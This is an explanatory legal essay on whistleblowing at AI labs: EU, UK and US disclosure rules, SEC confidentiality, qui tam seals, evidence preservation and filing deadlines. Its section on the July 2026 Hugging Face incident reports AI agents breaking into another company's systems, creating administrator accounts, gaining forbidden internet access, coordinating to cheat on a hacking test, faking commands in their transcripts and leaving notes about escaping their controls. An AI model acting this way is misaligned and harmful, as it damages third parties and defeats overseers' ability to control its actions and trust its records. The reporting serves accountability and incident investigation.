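- The worker reasonably believes that the employer will harm them for reporting to it or to a prescribed person.
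- No prescribed person covers the subject, and the worker reasonably believes that telling the employer would probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.
- The worker has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

Britain's condition about evidence is much narrower than the EU's. A London employee who fears the lab will delete its logs cannot rely on this condition if a listed regulator covers the subject, even a slow one.

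The British test is more generous in one respect, because an earlier report to the employer alone can meet the last condition, with no fixed waiting period. But when a tribunal decides whether the disclosure was reasonable, it must consider what the employer or regulator did about the earlier report, or could have been expected to do. It also considers who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else.

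Section 43H covers "exceptionally serious" failures. The worker does not need to have reported the failure earlier, or to fear retaliation or the loss of evidence, but the other requirements of section 43G still apply. The failure must actually be exceptionally serious; it is not enough for the worker to believe that it is. A tribunal would be more likely to find a missing bioweapons test exceptionally serious than an exaggerated revenue figure.

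The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which created these sections, originally also required good faith. Parliament removed that condition in 2013, so an employee who resents the lab can still qualify.

In Britain, a disclosure can also qualify when no law has been broken, if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The safety tester might therefore have a stronger claim in London than in Paris, despite Britain's stricter rules on going to the press.

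### Halet v. Luxembourg

Human rights law can protect an employee who reveals lawful conduct. In 2012 Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a French journalist 16 documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. The documents became part of the "LuxLeaks" revelations about how companies legally used Luxembourg to pay very little tax.

PwC dismissed Halet. The Luxembourg courts convicted him and eventually fined him €1,000. They also ordered him to pay PwC one euro in compensation, according to the law firm DeBandt.

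Halet argued that his conviction violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The convention is separate from the EU, and both France and Britain are parties to it. He lost before a panel of the European Court of Human Rights in 2021 but won by 12 votes to 5 before its Grand Chamber in February 2023 (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*).

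The court used six criteria from an earlier case, *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), which Yurttagül (2024) lists. The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) applied them as follows:

| Criterion | How the court applied it |
|---|---|
| Reporting channel | Going to the media was acceptable because the tax arrangements were lawful and part of PwC's normal business, so an internal complaint was unlikely to achieve anything |
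| Authenticity | The documents were genuine |
| Good faith | Halet had not acted for money or to harm PwC |
| Public interest | The documents made an essential contribution to an existing debate about corporate tax |
| Harm | The national courts should have considered more than the harm to PwC, but the public interest also outweighed the data theft, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to PwC's customers |
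| Severity of the penalty | A criminal conviction was disproportionate, especially after he had already lost his job |

The Luxembourg courts had given the documents little weight because they revealed nothing essentially new. The Grand Chamber found this too restrictive, since information can still matter when the public has been discussing a subject for years. This ruling could help an AI employee whose documents confirm a danger that researchers have long debated. The court would also weigh the harm from publication, which could be severe if the documents helped people build a weapon.

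An employee cannot use *Halet* to sue a lab in the European Court of Human Rights, because the convention binds governments. The employee would bring a claim against the lab in national courts and ask them to interpret national law in line with Article 10. They could take a complaint against the state to the European court only after the claim failed.

### A leak in Paris and a leak in London

Suppose the engineer's lab has offices in Paris and London and sells a powerful general-purpose model across Europe. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the lab to evaluate the model's risks. The lab told regulators and investors it had run an important safety test, but it had not. On January 12, an employee in Paris reports this to the responsible French authority, and an employee in London reports it to a prescribed British regulator.

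By May 12, neither has heard anything. Both tell the same newspaper, without taking payment, and give it the log showing that nobody ran the test. The lab then fires them.

Assuming French law follows the directive, the Paris employee has a good claim if the three-month limit applies, because it ended in April. But the lab could argue that a technical investigation justified six months and that the employee should therefore have waited until July. The directive does not expressly require an authority to tell the reporter that it is taking the extra time.

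The French authority might also have been investigating without telling the employee. The ground about inaction requires that no appropriate action "was taken", whereas the other two grounds depend on what the employee reasonably believed. An employee who mistook the authority's silence for inaction could therefore lose this protection. The employee would reply that the authority had broken its duty to give feedback. A written request in April, asking whether the authority needed more time, would make that reply much stronger.

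The London employee meets the condition about an earlier report, and no fixed waiting period applies. The tribunal would instead decide whether it was reasonable to go to a newspaper after four months. The employee's case would be stronger if the model was still on sale and the regulator had ignored two reminders. The lab could argue that four months is a short time for a complicated investigation.

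| Question | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| Was four months long enough? | Yes under the three-month limit, but not if the authority was justified in taking six | No fixed limit, so it depends on what was reasonable |
| What if the regulator was secretly investigating? | Could defeat the ground about inaction | One factor in deciding what was reasonable |
| Could the employee have gone to the press on the first day? | Yes, with reasonable grounds to believe that there was an imminent danger or that an authority would be ineffective | Yes, if the failure was exceptionally serious or a section 43G condition applied, and going to the press was reasonable |
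| Would payment from the newspaper matter? | Article 15 does not forbid it | It would probably end protection |

Neither employee is certain to win, but a colleague in California who leaked the same log would have no comparable claim.

### Can employees rely on protection with conditions?

The main argument for conditional protection is that it gives officials the first chance to act but does not leave the employee dependent on them. The time limits also put pressure on authorities, because a complaint they ignore may become public. According to the directive's recitals, one reason for the deadlines is to avoid "unnecessary public disclosures."

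The main objection is that employees must decide whether to go public before any court has ruled on what "appropriate", "reasonable" or "exceptionally serious" means in their case. Halet won about ten years after his leak, and judges disagreed about the same facts throughout. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argues that the European court's judgment still falls short. National differences add to the uncertainty. Koivula and Koch report that EU countries have adopted the right to go public in different ways, often allowing it only as a last resort.

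This objection is serious, but it applies much more to some grounds than to others. An employee who reported to an authority can prove when they reported, what they said and that they got no reply. Someone who skipped the authority has to persuade a court that the danger was imminent or that the authority would have failed. Reporting first removes much of the uncertainty, and EU governments could remove more by requiring authorities to tell the employee when they need six months to reply. The directive allows this because it sets only minimum standards.

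The uncertain protection under European and British law is still better than none, provided that employees do not mistake it for a guarantee. American law is more predictable for someone considering a leak from a private lab, mainly because it usually does not protect them.

If an AI system already on the market could cause irreversible damage within six weeks, an employee in Paris cannot wait three months for an answer before going public. They would have to rely on the imminent-danger ground, and a court might not decide until years later whether their fear was reasonable.

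## Secret investigations and sealed lawsuits

A regulator that stays silent for months after a tip may be ignoring it, or may be keeping an investigation secret from the company. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the agency generally keeps investigations confidential to make them more effective and to protect the privacy of the people involved. Unless the SEC brings charges, its staff will not confirm an investigation exists or say how it is going. An investigation can last for years, and staff can close it without charging anyone, so the person who sent the tip often cannot tell whether it had any effect.

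### The covert stage

If the SEC received the engineer's tip about the missing safety test, staff could begin by interviewing people outside the lab, such as former members of the safety team. A witness who doesn't know what others have said, or which documents the SEC already has, takes a bigger risk by distorting the truth. Once the lab learns of the inquiry, its lawyers will interview the same people, and their accounts may start to match even if nobody intends to lie. A public announcement could also lead people to destroy important documents, according to an older SEC statement.

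An insider who still works at the lab can make this stage much more productive. The engineer could tell investigators what the test log is called, which system holds it and who can explain it. If the lab later handed over incomplete records, the engineer might notice what was missing. But this help depends on the lab not suspecting the engineer, who would lose access if fired.

The secret stage usually ends when investigators contact the lab. SEC staff can ask it to provide documents and interviews voluntarily, or issue subpoenas if they have a formal order of investigation. Either step alerts the lab, though a request for two years of safety records reveals less about the source than a request for one log.

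Secrecy helps an investigation less when the target already expects one. California's attorney general announced his subpoena to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, so the company learned little from the announcement. The engineer's lab, by contrast, may believe that nobody outside knows about the missing test.

Press reports can also start an investigation, as they did in John Doe's and Desiree Fixler's cases. But the companies could read those reports as soon as the SEC could, so investigators had little chance to begin in secret.

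### How a news story can identify its source

The SEC's duty to protect a tipster's identity applies to its officials but does not extend to newspapers. A reporter who promises never to name a source may still publish enough for the company to identify them.

In November 2026 the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn told a journalists' event that withholding a source's name is no longer enough to protect them, according to National Law Review. Companies can search email and computers quickly and cheaply to find a leaker. Kohn urged reporters to protect secondary details too, even if that delays a story or leaves something out. His example was Reality Winner, a government contractor who leaked a classified report in 2017. By his account, The Intercept agreed not to publish her name but gave the government a copy of the document, which contained information that could lead back to her.

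A news story that quoted the engineer's test log would create the same problem. The lab could check who had opened the file and might find six people, only one of whom had complained. A tip to the SEC gives the lab fewer clues because the agency publishes nothing at that stage.

### The steps of a qui tam suit

SEC confidentiality comes mostly from the agency's own practices. The False Claims Act goes further by requiring a relator, a private person who sues on the government's behalf, to keep the lawsuit itself secret at first.

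Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 in response to Civil War suppliers who sold the government decrepit horses, weapons that would not fire and supplies that did not exist (Judge Dever, *ACLU v. Holder*, 2011). It added the secrecy rules in 1986.

Suppose the engineer's lab, besides misleading investors, also sold its model to a federal agency under a contract that required the safety test, then certified in its invoices that it had run the test. Under the U.S. Code, a qui tam suit would go through these steps:

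1. The engineer files a complaint in federal court under seal. The clerk also seals the docket sheet, so the lab cannot find the case by searching court records.
2. The engineer gives the government the complaint and a written disclosure of "substantially all material evidence and information" the engineer has.
3. The government has 60 days to investigate. It can ask the judge for extensions by showing "good cause", and it can keep its reasons secret from the lab.
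4. The government decides whether to join. If it joins, it takes the lead, and the engineer normally gets 15% to 25% of the proceeds. If it declines, the engineer can continue alone for 25% to 30%.
5. The court unseals the complaint and the lab receives a copy. The lab has at least 20 days before it must respond.

Some secrecy can continue after the fifth step. If the engineer's demands for evidence would interfere with a related government investigation, a judge can postpone them for 60 days and then extend the delay.

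Dever gives four reasons for the initial 60-day seal. It gives the government time to check whether it is already investigating the same fraud, and to investigate the allegations before deciding whether to join the lawsuit. It also avoids tipping off the suspect and protects the reputation of a company that the government has not yet decided to accuse.

A relator's lawsuit normally becomes public with the relator's name on it, whereas an SEC tipster can remain anonymous after a case ends. A lab that doesn't know about a sealed lawsuit cannot fire the relator because of it, so a relator fired during the seal for making some other complaint will need to show that the Act protected that complaint.

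Relators filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2025, and the Justice Department reported more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments from new and earlier suits. According to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, $2.29 billion of that total came from cases the government had declined to join. A refusal to join therefore doesn't mean a case is worthless. These figures overstate the money collected because, according to TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, they include large judgments under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen.

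### The public disclosure bar and the first-to-file rule

Publicity can prevent a qui tam suit altogether. Under the public disclosure bar, a court must dismiss the suit if "substantially the same allegations or transactions" have already come out in one of these ways:

- in a federal hearing in which the government or its agent is a party;
- in a federal report, hearing, audit or investigation, including one by Congress;
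- in the news media.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a state case, so its complaint does not fit the first two categories, but newspaper articles about it fit the third.

A case can avoid the bar if the government opposes dismissal or the relator qualifies as an "original source". Before 2010, the government could not prevent dismissal by opposing it. The earlier wording, which the U.S. Code (2010) preserves, took away the court's jurisdiction unless the attorney general had brought the case or the relator was an original source with "direct and independent knowledge".

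Today, a relator can qualify as an original source by voluntarily giving the government the information before it becomes public. After that, a relator can still qualify if their knowledge is independent of the published allegations and "materially adds" to them, but they must give it to the government before suing.

Being the newspaper's source is not enough. If the engineer told a reporter everything and the paper printed it all, the engineer might have nothing left to add. But if the engineer told the Justice Department before talking to the reporter, it would not matter how much the paper printed. Telling California's attorney general first, which can help under the SEC's award rules, would probably not help here because the Act refers to the federal government.

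Under the first-to-file rule, while one qui tam suit is pending, nobody except the government may bring a related suit based on the same facts. A colleague who filed a day before the engineer could block the engineer's suit, even if the engineer had better evidence. The engineer might not find out for months, because the colleague's complaint would also be under seal.

### State Farm v. Rigsby

The leading case on what happens when relators break the seal arose from Hurricane Katrina. The insurer State Farm sold homeowners its own policies, which covered wind damage, and federally backed policies, which covered flood damage. Cori and Kerri Rigsby, who assessed damaged homes for a State Farm contractor, alleged that State Farm had told them and other adjusters to record wind damage as flood damage so that the government would pay.

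The Rigsbys filed under seal in April 2006, and the judge extended the seal several times. Their lawyer at the time, Dickie Scruggs, emailed journalists at ABC, the Associated Press and the *New York Times* a sealed filing that revealed the lawsuit. All three ran stories about the alleged fraud, but none mentioned the suit. The Rigsbys also met a congressman, who later criticised State Farm in public without mentioning the suit. The judge partly lifted the seal in January 2007 and removed it completely that August. The government declined to join the suit.

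In 2011 State Farm asked the judge to dismiss the case because of the leaks. The judge considered the harm to the government, the severity of the leaks and whether the Rigsbys had acted in bad faith, then let the case continue. The Rigsbys later won at trial on a test claim about one damaged house.

In *State Farm Fire & Cas. Co. v. United States ex rel. Rigsby* (2016), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that breaking the seal does not automatically end a case. The False Claims Act requires the seal but sets no penalty for violating it, whereas other parts of the Act expressly require dismissal. The justices also reasoned that Congress created the seal mainly to protect the government. Automatic dismissal would hurt the government by depriving it of a relator's help, and the government had argued against it.

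Even after this decision, judges can respond to a leak by dismissing the case, imposing fines or disciplining lawyers. The Court suggested that a dismissal in this case might well have survived appeal, given Scruggs's questionable conduct. The Rigsbys escaped a lesser penalty partly because State Farm had asked only for dismissal. They were also fortunate that no journalist revealed the lawsuit while it was fully sealed. A relator who posted "I have filed a sealed suit against my lab" would have a much harder time arguing that the leak was harmless or accidental.

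As worded, the seal covers only the complaint, not the underlying facts. The engineer could therefore tell a reporter that the lab skipped a test, without mentioning the lawsuit, and argue that this did not break the seal. But the story would still warn the lab, and the engineer would risk dismissal and a confidentiality claim, as with any leak.

### A false safety test in a federal contract

Suppose the engineer wants both to sue and to tell the public. The table compares three ways to do it.

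| Order of events | Does the public disclosure bar block the suit? | Could a colleague file first? | What does the lab know early on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sues under seal, then speaks after the court lifts it | No, because nothing was public when the engineer sued | Only by filing before the engineer does | Probably nothing |
| Gives the federal government the evidence, then speaks to a newspaper, then sues | No, because the engineer is an original source | Yes, until the engineer sues | What the newspaper prints |
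| Speaks to a newspaper, then gives the federal government the evidence, then sues | Yes, unless the engineer materially adds to the story or the government opposes dismissal | Yes, until the engineer sues | What the newspaper prints |

A colleague who filed a lawsuit after the story was published would also have to overcome the public disclosure bar, but could do so with valuable evidence of their own.

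The order can also affect the engineer's award. If the government joined the case and collected $30 million, the engineer would normally receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million. If the court found that the suit rested mainly on information from the news media, the maximum would be $3 million, and the court could award less. Information that the relator provided does not trigger this cap, so the engineer could argue that a story based on the engineer's own leak should not trigger it either, but suing first would avoid that dispute.

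AI contracts fit the government's current interests fairly well. Ropes & Gray's *False Claims Act Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is putting more resources into military procurement fraud and cybersecurity compliance. But an agency that wants to keep using a lab's model may not welcome a lawsuit about it.

A recent case over vaccine testing shows how much that can matter. *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026) describes how Brook Jackson spent about two weeks in 2020 overseeing sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Her employer, Ventavia, fired her the same day.

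Jackson filed a sealed suit in January 2021. She later alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, and that the government would not otherwise have authorised and bought the vaccine. The government declined to join, and the court unsealed her complaint. The government later joined the case to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence. On November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal.

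The engineer could lose control of a case in the same way if officials decided the lab's model was important to national security. But filing under seal first would not have kept the allegations secret forever. Jackson's allegations became public once the government declined to join her case, years before it ended.

Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that she engaged in protected activity or that Ventavia knew about it, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that her claim failed. An engineer who complains only about poor testing could face a similar problem. A complaint that the lab is charging the government for a test it never ran would be safer, because it shows an effort to stop fraud on federal funds.

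### Are qui tam suits constitutional?

A lab could also argue that private people have no right to sue on the government's behalf. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they used false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. A federal judge in Florida dismissed the case in September 2024, ruling that relators are officers of the United States and that, under the Constitution, they must be appointed by the president or another proper authority.

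The government defended the Act on appeal and won on September 1, 2026. The Eleventh Circuit's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) holds that relators are not officers because they have no continuing position. A relator's role lasts for one case, brings at most a single payment and cannot pass to a successor. Four other federal appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges, including the Ninth Circuit, whose 1993 decision covers California.

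The companies also argue that the Act gives private people executive power that belongs to the president, and that the president has too little control over how they use it. The Eleventh Circuit sent both arguments back to the trial court. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices and some Fifth Circuit judges have shown interest in hearing such arguments.

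The argument about control looks weaker after Jackson's case, because the government ended her suit against her wishes and the Supreme Court has told judges to allow such dismissals in all but the most exceptional cases. This does not fully answer the objection that a private person should not be able to start the case at all. The engineer can still sue for now. If the Supreme Court eventually struck down private suits, the attorney general could still use the engineer's evidence to bring a case, but the engineer could no longer start one or continue one alone.

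### What a long seal hides from the public

Congress set the initial seal at 60 days, but the Rigsbys' complaint did not become fully public for about 16 months. An AI lab could release several new models in that time. If the skipped test was meant to check whether a model helps people make weapons, the public could keep using a dangerous system while the best evidence against it stayed under seal.

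The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups made a similar objection in a 2009 lawsuit against the seal. ACLU of Virginia's *Divided Court of Appeals Upholds Overreaching Secrecy Provisions of Federal Anti-Fraud Law* argues that the government had used sealed cases to cover up serious public health and safety allegations for months and sometimes years.

The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, rejected the challenge two to one in 2011. It agreed that the government has a compelling interest in protecting fraud investigations and found the seal narrow enough to serve that interest. It did not rule on the claim that the seal stops relators from speaking, because the groups had not identified a relator willing to speak to them, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Fernando Galindo* (2011).

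Whistleblower advocates were divided. The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, was one of the groups that sued. But Whistleblower Network News' *4th Circuit upholds the FCA's seal, 2-1* (2011) called the decision a victory for whistleblowers, who rely on the seal to avoid retaliation and preserve evidence.

The government's reply justifies a short seal much better than a long one. Investigators need time to question witnesses before the company prepares its defence, but that advantage shrinks once they have interviewed the main witnesses and collected the records. A judge has to approve each extension, which should prevent needless delay, but in practice the judge hears mainly from the government. The lab may not know the case exists, and the people its model might harm don't know either.

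A judge can lift only part of a seal. In the Rigsbys' case, the judge partially lifted the seal so that another court could learn about the suit. A judge could similarly let the government warn a model's users about a missing safety test while keeping the relator's name and the rest of the evidence secret. The lab would then know that someone had talked, but a continuing danger to the public could justify that.

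## Evidence, deadlines and the cost of waiting

Keeping an investigation secret protects evidence from an executive who might destroy it on purpose. But a company that doesn't know about the investigation has no reason to stop routinely deleting old records, for example with software that erases chat messages every 90 days. A news story warns the executive, but it can also give the company a legal duty to turn that software off.

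Publicity can also prompt an agency to start investigating, as it did in John Doe's and Desiree Fixler's cases, and bring in witnesses who thought nobody else had noticed the problem. But a company can more easily discredit a witness who comes forward after a detailed article by arguing that the witness is repeating what it said. Executives can also use the article to coordinate their accounts.

### When the preservation duty begins

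In American federal courts, a company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, including one by a regulator. The duty can begin before anyone files a case or sends a subpoena. Companies usually respond with a litigation hold, which tells staff to keep certain records and suspends automatic deletion. California's courts have a similar rule, and a state appeals court held in 2023 that the duty begins when a lawsuit is probable or likely.

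After New York's attorney general asked AI insiders for tips, Mondaq advised companies that they may need a legal hold on documents if they reasonably anticipate an investigation by her office. Her appeal went to the whole industry, so it probably created no duty to preserve documents for a lab with no reason to think it had broken the law. A lab whose executives knew they had misled investors would have more trouble arguing that it didn't anticipate an investigation.

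An internal report can also start the lab's duty to preserve evidence, depending on what it contains. If the engineer tells a manager about "problems with the evals", the lab can plausibly say it didn't expect a lawsuit. That claim is much harder to make after a written complaint that the lab raised money by describing a test nobody ran. The engineer can strengthen the complaint by naming the test log and asking the lab to keep it.

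The duty also applies to employees who expect to sue. Disappearing messages, like those in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, could therefore damage an employee's own case.

### What happens when records disappear

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records in federal civil cases. A judge can impose sanctions under it only if three things are true:

- the company had a duty to keep the record when it lost it;
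- it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it;
- nobody can restore the record or replace it from another source.

If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the SEC tell a jury about the missing log. The judge can go further only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, and even gross carelessness does not meet that test. If there was such intent, the jury may presume that the log was unfavourable to the company, or the judge may decide the case against the company.

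During its lawsuit with the game developer Epic, Google kept letting employees choose whether to save certain chats, which otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence. He later told jurors that they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic.

Deliberately destroying evidence can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. Congress passed this section as part of Sarbanes-Oxley, but it applies to private companies too. The investigation need not have started, because the section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter. An executive who deleted the engineer's test log to keep it from the SEC could be guilty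 even if the SEC had not begun looking into the lab. A manager who ran the test late and changed the date on the results could also be guilty.

Neither rule helps much if the lab erased the log on its normal schedule before it expected any trouble. Section 1519 is also limited to federal matters, so destroying records to frustrate a purely state inquiry would fall mainly under state law. In California, this is a misdemeanour.

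### Evidence that perishes at an AI lab

The engineer's case depends on ordinary business records, such as the investor presentation, and on technical records that can be harder to preserve:

- **Agent logs** record what an AI system did. They can be enormous, which gives a lab a reason to delete them.
- **Reasoning transcripts** contain the text a model wrote while deciding what to do. They can suggest why it acted, though a model may not write down all its reasoning.
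- **Test results** show whether a test took place, when, and with what settings. A summary in a slide deck cannot replace them.
- **Model versions** let an investigator repeat a test. If a lab keeps only its newest version, nobody can check how the earlier one would have behaved.
- **Chat messages** often provide the best evidence of what employees knew, and many companies delete them automatically.

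An ordinary litigation hold may miss some of these records. A lawyer might tell staff to keep their email without knowing that a separate system overwrites model versions every month. An insider who tells investigators when each system deletes its records may save evidence that a general demand would not preserve.

### Who held the records in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that evidence of an AI incident can be spread across several companies. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the messages they sent each other, and the models. Hugging Face had records of what happened on its servers. The agents had also stored files in an account on another company's service.

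Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. It did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20 it found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files it had preserved from the outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the same account in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

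The Hugging Face incident is only modest evidence that publicity speeds up an investigation. The company's announcement may have helped it and OpenAI compare evidence quickly, but OpenAI's discovery of the stolen credentials would probably have led it to Hugging Face anyway. The announcement also came from a victim, which didn't risk retaliation from an employer as an insider might.

OpenAI had to stop the attack and preserve evidence of it, and those aims can conflict. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, began rebuilding the affected systems and reimaged compromised machines. Reimaging wipes a machine and reinstalls its software, so evidence on it survives only if someone copies it first. OpenAI also moved versions of the main research model into restricted storage and removed the other copies. This keeps the model available as evidence, but outsiders must rely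 on OpenAI for access.

Even Hugging Face had to ask for OpenAI's records. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, made the request publicly on X, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026).

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general warned Sam Altman in a letter to preserve evidence, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026), published on August 3, thirteen days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their demand included notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's duty to preserve such records had probably begun by July 20, when it had evidence that its agents might have broken into another company. The letter still mattered because it identified particular records and would make it very hard for OpenAI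 to claim that a later deletion was an accident.

### What METR could establish

METR investigated with OpenAI's permission and could not compel it to produce anything. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

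The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had created, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could study the logs only on OpenAI's premises, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the newspaper that they learned some of the most important facts on their last day.

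METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and were trying to cheat on a hacking test. Some of the records were unreliable because the agents had tampered with them. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had reset and wiped it.

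To check how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It estimated that it had well over 95% of the agents that wrote relevant messages and a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That is good coverage for reconstructing the attack, but it would be less reassuring if a case depended on one particular command.

METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it. In late July METR had called for investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without the model, the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not test how they would have behaved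 in other conditions.

METR also had too many transcripts to read, so it analysed them with AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often accepted the agents' account of their behaviour. A regulator investigating a large AI incident would face the same problem unless it had many more people, much more time or a more reliable model.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded its own response to the incident, so METR could establish much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27, staff investigating an alert linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that it didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident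 response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

An insider could help test that account by telling investigators who discussed the June alert and where. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and accused OpenAI of knowingly letting the tests continue. But METR had not determined when OpenAI learned of the behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and produce records of how it handled rogue AI activity.

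OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the basic terms of the engagement. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction choices. That candour makes the report more credible, but a government case needs records that the company cannot withhold.

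### Deadlines for employees and governments

Legal claims usually expire long after chat messages are gone, but some employees have only a few months to act. The table lists the main deadlines under the laws covered so far.

| Claim | Who brings it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation | Employee, to the Labor Department | 180 days after the retaliation or after learning of it |
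| National Labor Relations Act | Employee, to the labor board | Six months |
| Dodd-Frank retaliation | Employee, in federal court | Safest within three years of learning the key facts, and within six of the retaliation |
| False Claims Act retaliation | Employee, in federal court | Three years |
| California § 1102.5 | Employee, in state court | Normally three years, but possibly one for the civil penalty |
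| New York § 740 | Employee, in state court | Two years |
| British whistleblower claim | Worker, to an employment tribunal | Traditionally three months; a 2025 act provides for six |
| SEC civil penalty | SEC | Five years after the violation |
| SEC recovery of profits from a knowing fraud | SEC | Ten years |
| Federal securities fraud prosecution | Justice Department | Six years |
| Fraud on federal funds under the False Claims Act | Government or private person | Six years, or three after the responsible official learns the key facts, up to ten in total |
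| California unfair competition | Attorney general | Four years |
| SB 53 penalty | Attorney general | Probably one year, because SB 53 sets no deadline of its own |

Reporting a concern to a manager, a reporter or the SEC does not pause the deadline for filing a retaliation claim. If a publicly traded lab dismisses an employee who then waits seven months for the company to reconsider, the Sarbanes-Oxley claim will normally have expired. The employee could still have a Dodd-Frank claim, but only if they wrote to the SEC before the dismissal.

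The government's time limit for suing can also start before it knows about a violation. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the five-year limit for seeking a civil penalty starts when a fraud takes place, not when the SEC discovers it. If an engineer reports a false statement four and a half years after it was made, the SEC has six months to investigate and sue, unless the lab agrees to extend the deadline. Once the deadline passes, the SEC could still try to recover profits from a knowing fraud, but it could no longer seek a civil penalty.

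The short deadline for imposing penalties under SB 53 could matter most to AI insiders. If a lab employee spends a year pursuing a complaint inside the company, California might run out of time to impose a fine.

### The race to the Justice Department

The Justice Department rewards individuals for tips and declines to prosecute some companies that report themselves. When Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, announced the reward programme in August 2024, she said the two policies should lead companies and individuals to come forward sooner. She warned that, with few exceptions, "you need to be first in the door" (Monaco, in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks on New Corporate Whistleblower Awards*).

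An employee who first reports through the company's system can still seek an award by giving the Department of Justice the information within 120 days of the internal report, which may also increase the award, according to a department fact sheet. The company has the same 120 days to report itself. Under a policy the department adopted in March 2026, the company can remain eligible for a declination even if the employee told the government first (The Washington Times, 2026).

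Suppose the engineer's lab charged a federal agency for the safety test it never ran. If the engineer reports this to both the company hotline and the Justice Department on March 1, the lab can still qualify for leniency by reporting itself by June 29. If the engineer tells only the department, the lab has no internal complaint to rely on. It would normally have to report before the department learned of the fraud, and after the engineer's tip it would be too late.

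The lab must also report to the right agency. According to Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), telling only a regulator, such as the SEC, doesn't qualify. The lab must cooperate fully and fix the problem, and serious or widespread misconduct can disqualify it.

A press report could close this route for a lab that has received no internal complaint. The ordinary policy requires a company to come forward before there is an imminent threat of a government investigation, and a detailed story about fraud may create that threat. The lab would then have less reason to confess and hand over its records, though it could still seek lighter treatment by cooperating.

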